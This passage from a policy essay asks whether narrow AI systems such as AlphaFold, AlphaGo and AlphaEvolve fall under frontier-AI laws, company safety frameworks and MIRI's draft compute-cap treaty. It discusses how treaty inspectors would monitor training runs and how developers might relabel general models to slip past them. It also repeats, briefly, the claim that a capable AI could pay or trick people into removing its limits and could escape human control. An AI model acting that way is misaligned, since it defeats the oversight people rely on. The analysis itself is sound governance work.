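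- **New guidelines:** It could drop the language requirement, or count a model that performs many tasks within one specialised field.
- **An amendment:** Legislators could allow the Commission to designate hazardous models whether or not they are general-purpose.
- **Other laws:** The EU could add biological models to its export controls or cover them in biosecurity legislation.

They prefer designation together with new guidelines, because the Commission could do both quickly. An amendment would take much longer but would address the problem more directly. It would let regulators act on a specific danger without pretending that a protein model is general, and it wouldn't impose new duties on harmless models just because they are broad. The export controls wouldn't stop misuse inside the EU.

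The United States briefly had a rule that applied whether or not a model was general-purpose. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required companies to report certain large training runs and safety-test results to the federal government. Its interim threshold was 10^26 operations for most models, but only a thousandth of that, 10^23, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

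The largest version of ESM3, offered through an online service, would have exceeded the order's biological threshold about ten times over. AlphaFold 2 and the version of ESM3 that anybody can download would have fallen below it, so the order would not have covered them. Training compute is easy to estimate in advance, but it is a poor measure of danger in a field where a small model can be very good at one task. A low compute threshold could still help decide which models to examine, provided that the stricter duties depended on what the examination found.

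Governments can also regulate the physical steps that software can't perform. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that an April 2026 meeting of the International Dialogue on AI Safety in London called for tiered oversight and for international coordination on screening orders for custom-made DNA and RNA. Screening works the same way whether a customer got a design from a chatbot, a protein model or a textbook. China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 regulates biotechnology research by risk level and bars individuals from possessing controlled equipment. These measures don't depend on what counts as general AI, though they can fail if a supplier doesn't comply.

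### Company policies set thresholds by domain

AI companies' own safety policies put more weight on specific dangers. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement separately. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" level, with stronger safeguards at Critical. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity without being equally advanced in biology.

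OpenAI used the Critical level for the first time in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities. The decision depended on what Astra could do in one field, not on how much computation was used to train it or how many other tasks it could perform.

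A threshold of this kind would work well for a narrow system. A model that could only find and exploit software flaws, but did so as well as Astra, might reach the same Critical level. Yet the EU would probably not consider it general-purpose, and it wouldn't be a foundation model under California's law. But Astra itself is a general model, so we can't tell from its designation how OpenAI would treat a specialized one.

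California gives these policies some legal force. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the state can fine it up to a million dollars per violation for not following it. But the requirement covers only frontier models. Google has to apply its framework to any Gemini model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but can choose whether to apply it to AlphaFold. A company that makes only protein models doesn't need a framework.

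## Would proposals to halt or slow frontier AI allow narrow systems?

Most proposals to halt or slow frontier AI would allow narrow systems in principle. Short public statements usually name a target, such as superintelligence, and leave whoever writes the rules to set the boundary. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It would not restrict AlphaFold 2, but a training run like AlphaGo Zero's would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

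### Public letters and statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The letter did not ask for a pause in all AI development, but it is unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" means for a system that can't write. AlphaFold was far better than GPT-4 at predicting protein structures but could do almost nothing else. If power had been measured by training compute, narrow systems would have fallen well below the limit. GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty, and AlphaGo Zero used about a thirtieth of that.

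The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is clearer about its target. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The prohibition wouldn't cover AlphaFold, which is superhuman in only one domain. The statement doesn't say whether the prohibition would cover work that makes superintelligence easier to build, such as a narrow system that designs better AI chips.

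In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about being able to slow AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi distinguishes having the option to slow down from using it, and argues that preparation has to start now. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

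Companies that agreed to coordinate their pace of AI development would have to decide which systems the agreement covered. If it covered only the most capable general-purpose models, AlphaFold would be unaffected. AlphaEvolve would be a harder case, because Google has used it to speed up Gemini's training.

### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes deciding which AI systems to restrict based on three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (broad scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He argues that systems with high degrees of all three are the most dangerous, and that nobody should build them until we can guarantee that they are secure.

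Systems with only one of the properties worry him least. His examples are a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, and AlphaGo, which he describes as "capable but narrow and very controllable". He calls controllable systems "Tool AI" and thinks they can provide almost everything people want from AI. AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve would come out roughly like this on his three properties:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
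|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low: it predicts a structure when someone supplies a sequence | Very low: it only predicts how atoms are arranged | Very high in its own domain |
| AlphaEvolve | Moderate: it works through many rounds alone, but a person sets the task and the scoring | Moderate: it can work on any problem whose solution is a program that another program can score | High on some of those problems |

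AlphaFold is clearly a tool in Aguirre's sense. AlphaEvolve is closer to the dangerous combination of all three properties, although engineers can read the code it produces and decide whether to use it. A developer could also use its underlying Gemini models in a much broader agent with far more autonomy. Anyone applying a rule based on the three properties would therefore have to assess both the model and the system built around it.

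The essay *stop ai now* also accepts that a system trained only on chess or Go is probably safe, however well it plays. It argues that other limits, such as a chatbot's lack of long-term memory, are less reassuring because a capable system could pay people to remove them or trick people into doing so. A Go network has no comparable way to get around the limits of its training.

Like the current laws, Aguirre's properties do not cover a system's effect on other systems. A much better AlphaChip would still count as a harmless tool under them, although it could help build the kind of system Aguirre wants to prevent.

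### The compute limits in MIRI's draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. Stated that simply, the cap would ignore how general a system is and treat a Go program and a chatbot alike.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also start from compute but add exemptions. They wrote the draft for MIRI because they expect superintelligence built with present methods to escape human control and probably cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would run it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet. Their limits depend on the size of the training run:

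- **Up to 10^22 FLOP:** Developers need no approval.
- **From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP:** Developers must submit their code, data and expected compute in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** The run is prohibited.

Post-training, meaning any training after a model's pre-training, has a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP. This cap also applies to all further training of models that existed before the agreement.

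These limits are strict. The ceiling of 10^24 is a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and Scher and colleagues deliberately set it below the leading models of 2025. It also applies to narrow systems, whereas the laws now in force start by asking whether a model is general. Here is where three narrow systems would fall if someone trained them from scratch under the agreement:

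| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Treatment | Exemption needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | At most 7 × 10^21 | No approval | No |
| AlphaGo Zero | About 3 × 10^23 | Monitored | No, but inspectors must approve it |
| ESM3, largest version | 4.5 × 10^23 to 1.07 × 10^24 | Monitored or prohibited | Only if the higher figure is right |

How the draft would treat AlphaGo Zero depends on its definition of training, which explicitly includes "iterative self-play". If self-play didn't count, AlphaGo Zero's training compute would be about 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and it would need no approval. The protein model ESM3 is a borderline case. Its published compute is 7% above the ceiling, but an estimate based on its size and training data is less than half the ceiling.

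The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues calculate that the cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP. At that speed, a university could train AlphaFold 2 in about five days, AlphaGo Zero in seven months, and ESM3 in about two years, based on ESM3's published compute figure.

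### Who could get an exemption

The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the Coalition Technical Body make exceptions to the compute limits for safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and anything else its Director-General considers safe. An exception could allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that inspectors will approve a smaller run. The United States and China could each veto any exception.

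A large protein model for drug discovery would have a good chance of approval if it raised no concerns about biological weapons. A giant Go program would have a weaker case because it has no medical or scientific use, but the Director-General could still decide that it was safe. A developer who exceeded the limits without permission would face serious consequences, because the draft presumes that any such project, even a chess program, aims at superintelligence.

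The stricter limit on post-training would affect systems like AlphaProof, whose prover began as a pre-trained language model. Without an exemption, its developers could use at most 10^23 FLOP for further training, while a prover trained from scratch could use ten times as much with the inspectors' approval. The difference seems reasonable because a language model already has some general abilities that further training could strengthen.

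### Would the research ban have stopped AlphaZero?

A limit on compute becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP to reach today would take only 10^22 after about 4.2 years, and developers could then reach it without telling anyone.

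The draft therefore also restricts research. It covers the design of more efficient AI chips and improvements to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems" that would significantly raise their capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute they need. The Coalition Technical Body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring.

The draft exempts "application-specific AI research and development that does not advance general cognitive capabilities", which it calls "permitted and encouraged". Its examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. AlphaFold fits this description well, because it has an obvious application and hasn't made chatbots more capable.

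AlphaZero is harder to classify. Each trained network played only one game, so on a literal reading the work was not research on training general-purpose systems. But "application-specific" describes it poorly, because DeepMind was testing how far one learning algorithm could go rather than trying to meet a need for better chess software. A regulator in 2017 would have had to guess whether the algorithm would later help general models. DeepSeek later couldn't make AlphaGo Zero's cycle of search and training work for a language model, although games research did contribute to OpenAI's o1. The regulator would probably have allowed AlphaZero under monitoring.

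The list of approved techniques might have been a bigger obstacle. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, used enough compute that it would have required monitoring, and monitored runs can't use new methods. Inspectors would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of restricted research. DeepMind would have had to get its algorithm approved before training at full scale, even if the research behind it was legal.

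An exemption for narrow research could have allowed the development of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its inventors introduced it in 2017 for machine translation, so a regulator could easily have classified the work as translation research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed for language models by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A rule broad enough to cover every such case would also prohibit a lot of useful science, including some of the work behind AlphaFold.

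AlphaChip is the opposite case. It is very narrow, but Google's use of it to design better AI chips would be restricted research because of what the chips do. The same applies to AlphaEvolve's work on TPU circuits, but the 1% reduction it made in Gemini's training time would probably be allowed because it is not dramatic. In this respect, the draft handles spillovers better than Aguirre's three properties do.

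### Telling a narrow training run from a general one

Inspectors could easily identify many narrow runs. For example, a network that takes in protein sequences and produces atomic coordinates can't work as a chatbot. Inspectors would see the code and data before training began, and the Coalition Technical Body could ask for copies of the model during training and test the finished version. To check that a developer ran the declared code, inspectors could repeat a small part of the computation. If the results matched, the rest of the run was probably as declared.

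Language models are harder to judge because training them only on mathematics can also improve other kinds of reasoning, as Huan and colleagues found. An inspector who saw only mathematical problems in the data could reasonably call the run narrow and miss any improvement in the model's other reasoning. Checking what the model could do before the run would help. The ceiling on post-training also helps because it applies regardless of the training's purpose.

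Exemptions would also give developers a reason to describe their projects as medical or scientific. A developer could add a lot of medical text to a general model's training data and present the model as a diagnostic tool. Inspectors could test whether the model could also write software or plan military operations, but they would then need a rule for how much unrelated ability is acceptable.

Research is even harder to monitor, because developing a new algorithm may take only a few people and ordinary computers. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) calls this one of the plan's weak points. He suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, protecting whistleblowers, and placing auditors inside companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. He says he isn't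 sure this would work.

The number of people to monitor may be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. They propose sending auditors to organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. Auditing would be fairly easy at a drug company that uses AlphaFold, but much harder at a former frontier laboratory that claims to have switched to narrow products.

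Even an honest auditor with full access would need to know where the boundary between narrow and general systems lies. Critics worry that the treaty leaves that decision to a committee, which would face constant pressure to relax the rules and could appear to have drawn a good boundary when it hadn't. A reader of the draft suggested sharper tests. One would require developers to declare a specific task, such as predicting protein interactions, and would reject anything as broad as predicting text. Another would ban any system that would work well if other researchers copied it into a different domain.

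AlphaFold 2 would probably pass both tests, because its developers built so much of it around proteins. AlphaZero could pass the first if its developers declared chess as its task, but it might fail the second, since almost the same program also mastered shogi and Go. The second test comes closer to measuring spillover, but it could also ban a harmless method that works on several kinds of medical scan. One of the drafters replied that the team didn't yet have good answers about the details of the research rules. The draft relies on representatives of member countries to interpret the boundary and revise it as AI changes. Scher and colleagues hope the ban will do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that it may have to be fairly broad within AI.

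AlphaEvolve poses a further problem because it can improve chips or algorithms without training a model. An inspector would have to find out whether Gemini was being used to improve a delivery route or the next TPU, even though both uses run the same model on the same chips. Scher and colleagues say that checking what an existing model is being used for is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. In August 2025 they thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Since then, general coding agents have taken over a large share of the engineering at AI companies.

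## Should a narrow lead count under a promise not to advance the frontier?

Whether a narrow lead should count depends on why the developer made the promise. If the aim is to slow general AI, a narrow system should count only to the extent that it is likely to speed up general models. If the aim is to prevent a particular kind of harm, a dangerous system should count however narrow it is, even if it isn't the best in its field.

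### What Anthropic said

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made a statement of this kind in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). The company wrote that it generally didn't publish its capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but began releasing the model only once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed.

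The statement describes a wish and a publication practice, but it includes no promise to stay behind other companies. It also argues that safety researchers need frontier models because some problems and safety methods appear only at large scale.

Some people nevertheless believed that Anthropic had promised more. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it claimed new industry benchmarks "across a wide range of cognitive tasks". A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic AI made the right call* objected that one of Anthropic's investors had left private conversations believing the company had made a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". In a discussion of the 2023 statement *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, another commenter recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front but not at it, to avoid speeding up the race.

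Both reports are second-hand. Some employees reportedly said later that staying behind had been a general priority, never an explicit commitment. Others defended the release by saying Claude 3 was hardly better than GPT-4 on most tests. So people disagreed about what Anthropic had promised and whether Claude 3 would have broken that promise, even though Claude 3 is plainly a general-purpose model.

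The wording is even less helpful for narrow systems. Anthropic's statement defines capabilities research as work that makes AI "generally better at any sort of task", and gives game playing as one example. "Any sort of task" could mean tasks of every kind, which would exclude AlphaFold, or whichever task the researchers choose, which would include a stronger Go program. The definition also includes better reinforcement learning algorithms, so AlphaZero's algorithm would count under either reading, though the chess network it produced might not.

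The version the investor reportedly heard has different gaps. "The frontier" could mean the best result in one domain or the level of the best general models. "With a launch" would exempt a system that a company uses only internally. Google, for example, used AlphaEvolve to speed up Gemini's training before offering AlphaEvolve to customers.

### Four possible rules

A developer could make its promise clearer by not counting narrow leads. The best argument for this is the one behind Aguirre's three properties: people are effective because they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, so a machine with all three could replace them entirely, whereas a Go program can't. But the promise would have the same gap as his properties, since a narrow system can help build a general one. A company could keep its promise by never releasing the best chatbot, while developing a much better AlphaChip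 and selling the chips it designed to all its competitors.

The opposite rule is to count every narrow lead, since any exception, like those in MIRI's draft treaty, gives developers a reason to relabel their work. Without exceptions, outsiders would only have to check whether a product was the best at anything. But a chess program or weather model only slightly better than the previous best would then break the promise. The rule would block many useful tools that don't advance general AI, and developers would probably soon abandon it. Testing products for unrelated abilities, as inspectors could do under the treaty, would catch much of the relabelling while blocking fewer useful tools.

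Counting narrow leads by their expected spillover fits Anthropic's wording best, since the company wrote about the rate of progress. Suppose a new training method has a 10% chance of bringing general models forward by six months. The expected acceleration is 0.1 × 180 days, or 18 days. This speculative method would count for more than AlphaEvolve's measured 1% reduction in Gemini's training time, which was equivalent to about 2.3 days of growth in compute. But if the method's chance of success were 1%, the expected acceleration would be only 1.8 days, and nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance before the research is done. The developer would also be making the estimate, and it usually wants to go ahead.

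Past forecasts of spillover have a mixed record. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2018) called AlphaGo Zero a breakthrough because progress would no longer depend on human knowledge or good training data, and because research could spread beyond the few technology companies that held most of the data. The first prediction was partly right. DeepSeek's R1-Zero later learned to reason without worked examples, but it started from a model trained on human writing. The second prediction looks wrong for the general frontier, because a training run as large as Grok 4's would cost about $700 million at $2 per GPU-hour and the speed assumed earlier for a university's training run.

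A developer could also decide which systems count by how dangerous their domain is. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy partly does this. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* describes the original September 2023 version as promising stronger safeguards for more capable models. A rule based on hazard could cover a dangerous model that only works on proteins, which current frontier laws don't cover.

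But how hazardous a system is depends little on whether it leads its field. A protein model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous even if a competitor has a better one. The world's best Go program is harmless in itself, but it may still lead other countries to invest in AI. Hazard therefore works better as the basis for a separate promise. Using it to define "the frontier" would leave out most of the ways one AI system can speed up the development of another.

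### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

A narrow success can alarm or inspire competitors, who may then spend more on AI of every kind. The usual example is AlphaGo's effect on China. In July 2017, sixteen months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan called AI "a new focus of international competition", according to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and aimed to make China the world leader by 2030.

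Many people compare the match to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Americans learned from Sputnik that rockets mattered and that their country was behind. *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, an article on the website of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that China learned the same about AI from AlphaGo. The technology investor Kai-Fu Lee, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), wrote that China "plunged into an artificial intelligence fever" overnight, though he added that the excitement didn't quite equal America's reaction to Sputnik.

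Two professors who advised on the plan provide the most direct evidence. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that they called AlphaGo's mastery of Go a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their AI strategy immediately. Ding cites a 2017 article by New York Times reporter Paul Mozur. *China declares AI war with U.S* (Axios, 2017) also credits the Times for the comparison, so both accounts may come from the same professors.

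The accounts don't even agree on the match. Ding and the Council on Foreign Relations article refer to the one against Lee Sedol in March 2016, while an excerpt from Lee's book gives the role to the May 2017 match against the Chinese champion Ke Jie. The order of events, mostly from Ding, helps to judge both versions:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | China starts "Internet Plus", a digital policy that it later links to AI |
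| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Three ministries publish a plan for the robotics industry |
| July 2016 | China announces 15 science megaprojects, none of them for AI |
| February 2017 | "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" becomes the 16th megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo plays Ke Jie |
| June 2017 | The city of Tianjin announces a $5 billion AI fund |
| July 2017 | The State Council issues the national plan |

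The Ke Jie match came too late to be the main cause, because AI had become a megaproject three months earlier. The Lee Sedol match fits better, but AI was missing from the list of megaprojects four months after it, which is odd if the match made officials reconsider immediately. AI was added the following February, which is consistent with a slower effect of AlphaGo, but also with other causes.

Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, place the plan in a long tradition of using technology to solve domestic problems, such as the rising cost of health care in an ageing country. They also think that the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence, used AI to stay relevant. Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, based his proposals on social needs and the information available in China. Ding considers economic benefit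 the main motive and notes that Chinese officials also followed American AI strategy closely. Chinese AI companies had already received more investment from 2014 to 2016 than in all previous years combined.

AlphaGo probably made Chinese officials take AI more seriously and helped its supporters win funding. China would likely have adopted a national AI plan around that time anyway, perhaps a less ambitious one. It is less clear how much the plan advanced general AI, since it covered areas from transport to policing, and Creemers and colleagues expected private companies to lead the work.

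This effect also didn't depend on anyone copying AlphaGo's methods. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says 200 million people watched the match against Lee Sedol. DeepMind could have kept its research paper secret and still had much the same effect on China. For a developer worried about rivals, Anthropic's stated caution about demonstrations is therefore more relevant than its practice of not publishing.

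The effect of narrow systems on investment is harder to trace. *Anthropic AI made the right call* defends the release of Claude 3 by arguing that equally good products split the available investment and weaken the leader's pricing power. Even if this is right for chatbots, little of the argument applies to AlphaFold, which doesn't compete with ChatGPT for customers. Money can also flow from general AI to narrow science. According to Fortune, Hassabis considers commercial success vital to keeping resources such as AlphaFold free.

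### Would more work like AlphaFold slow general AI?

Narrow science projects might slow general AI, because researchers working on proteins aren't working on chatbots. Hassabis's remarks seem to support this. In 2025 he told the Guardian that, if he had had his way, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold". A year later, Cleo Abram read him this quotation in an interview and asked what had changed (Abram, in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*).

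Hassabis described an ideal in which the best scientists built general AI together, slowly and carefully, as physicists do at CERN. This might have taken one or two decades longer, but narrow systems like AlphaFold could have produced new medicines, materials and sources of energy in the meantime. Instead, he said, language turned out to be easier than expected, ChatGPT became unexpectedly popular, and companies found themselves in a "ferocious" commercial race. He also saw advantages in what happened, because the public can get used to AI gradually and millions of users find faults that internal testing misses.

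This is a preference about the order in which to develop AI. It doesn't show that AlphaFold slowed anything down, and other things Hassabis said suggest that it didn't. He wanted the narrow systems to use algorithms developed for general AI, so the two kinds of work would have supported each other. By his account, Google also had systems roughly equivalent to ChatGPT when OpenAI released it. He says Google's were delayed because their developers were too aware of the flaws to see how useful people would find them, and he doesn't blame a shortage of staff.

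AlphaFold can't have diverted much computing power either. GPT-3, released the same year AlphaFold 2 succeeded at CASP14, took at least 45 times as much compute to train. Skilled researchers are scarcer than computing power, and some of AlphaFold's developers would surely have been useful on language models. But moving them to biology slows the general frontier only if competitors don't make up for the lost work. Stanford GSB (2026) reports that Hassabis was still warning of a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories. While that race continues, more narrow science at one company would probably affect who leads in general AI more than how fast the field advances.

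One real diversion is easier to document, because Hassabis told Scientific American that DeepMind began AlphaFold roughly the day after returning from the match against Lee Sedol. The most famous success in Go therefore led its developers to another narrow system, though it may also have encouraged the Chinese government to invest in AI more broadly.

### Could narrow tools provide most of the benefits?

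Developers who promise not to build general AI give up less if narrow tools can do most of what people want from AI, and Aguirre thinks they can. He expects controllable tools to transform medicine, science and education, and he suggests combining them into larger systems that people still oversee. He thinks general AI would add the risk of losing control without enough extra benefit to justify it.

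AlphaFold is good evidence that one narrow tool can be very useful. Hassabis estimates that more than three million scientists use it. Because each prediction took ten seconds, his team worked out that it could predict the structures of all 200 million known proteins instead of waiting for requests. Biologists studying crops or neglected tropical diseases, who often have little money for laboratory work, got the results for free. Other researchers combined AlphaFold with experimental data to work out the structure of the nuclear pore complex, a huge ring of proteins that controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus.

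Critics of Aguirre's view expect AlphaFold to do far less for human welfare than general agents that could replace workers in many jobs. Medical progress also depends on factories, equipment and supply chains. More medical research in the 1920s would not have made MRI scanners widespread, for example, because the scanners needed other industries, including large-scale liquid helium production. On this view, general agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, so removing the danger would mean losing some of the benefits.

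Evidence from drug development gives both sides some support. Hassabis says knowing a protein's structure is only a small part of developing a drug. A new drug takes about ten years on average, and only around 10% of candidates get through clinical trials. He hopes to see dozens of drugs that AlphaFold helped develop in a few years' time. That timing is consistent with Hill and Stein, who have not found any shift in early drug development so far.

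But further narrow tools could help with other parts of drug development. Isomorphic Labs is building systems to design a drug molecule, predict how strongly it will bind to its target, and check it against the roughly 20,000 other proteins in the human body for possible side effects. At a 10% success rate, a company needs about ten candidates in trials for each drug that succeeds. Tools that raised the rate to 20% would halve that number, and they wouldn't need general abilities such as writing essays or planning projects.

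General agents would face clinical trials too, and couldn't make a five-year trial finish sooner just by reasoning faster. Their advantage would be in work that no single tool covers, such as running a laboratory or organizing a supply chain. Aguirre's case is therefore strongest for scientific problems that researchers can define precisely and whose answers they can check. It is weaker for the economy as a whole, where much of the work is harder to define or check. Whether narrow tools provide "most of the benefit" also depends on what one wants, since someone hoping for better medicines loses less by waiting for general AI than someone hoping to automate most jobs.

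### A test in five parts

We can combine these considerations into a test. It is our own synthesis, and no law or company uses it. It asks how broad a system is, whether other developers can reuse its methods in general models, how much it speeds up AI development, how rivals react, and how much direct harm it could do. These are the results for the four systems:

| | AlphaGo | AlphaFold | AlphaProof (2024) | AlphaEvolve |
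|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Very low: one game | Low: molecular structures | Low: proofs in Lean | Moderate: any problem with a program as its answer and a reliable score |
| Reusable method | Moderate: a general lesson about computation, but its tree search transferred poorly | Low: it mostly borrowed from language research | Uncertain: it may have helped Gemini Deep Think | Moderate: other strong models could run a similar loop |
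| Effect on AI development | None directly | None directly | Little known effect | Small but measured: 1% off Gemini's training time |
| Effect on rivals | Probably substantial, especially in China | Mostly among makers of other biology models | Possible: it may have encouraged OpenAI | Unknown |
| Direct hazard | None | Low on present evidence | Low | Depends on the task |

Adding up the five answers into one score would make little sense, because different promises have different purposes. Here is how the verdict changes with the reason for restraint:

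| Reason for the promise | Most relevant parts | Systems that should count |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid losing control of general AI | Breadth | Only AlphaEvolve, because of the Gemini models inside it |
| To slow AI progress | Method, AI development, rivals | AlphaGo and, to a lesser degree, AlphaEvolve; perhaps AlphaProof |
| To avoid an international race | Rivals | AlphaGo |
| To prevent misuse | Direct hazard | None of the four on present evidence, though a protein-design model might |

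AlphaFold is the easiest case because none of these reasons for counting a system applies to it. AlphaGo is the narrowest of the four systems, but two of the reasons apply to it. Its place in the table relies on hindsight. In early 2016, an assessor would have seen a program that played a board game and would probably not have foreseen its effect on the Chinese government. The same assessor might have expected more from its methods, because DeepMind was using Go to test learning techniques that it meant to use elsewhere.

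Hassabis told Abram that models like Gemini still need some of the ideas behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and that nobody has fully worked out how to add them. If someone does, AlphaGo's methods will have contributed more to general AI than they appear to have by 2026.

AlphaProof would have looked more worrying in advance than in hindsight. In 2024, a transfer to Gemini seemed likely because the same company develops both, but nobody has documented one. AlphaEvolve's effect was more predictable because Google deliberately used it on Gemini's training and Google's own chips.

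A developer has to decide whether a project is allowed before starting it, so the promise can't depend on what the project later leads to. If the promise is to slow general AI, a reasonable rule would exempt a narrow system unless it runs on a leading general model, its developer plans to use it for AI development, or its main purpose is to test a method for general models. AlphaFold would be exempt, AlphaEvolve would count, and AlphaGo and AlphaProof would need a closer look. The rule would still miss a harmless program that happened to start a race. To prevent that, a developer would have to avoid publicizing any impressive results, which is a lot to ask of a scientific laboratory.
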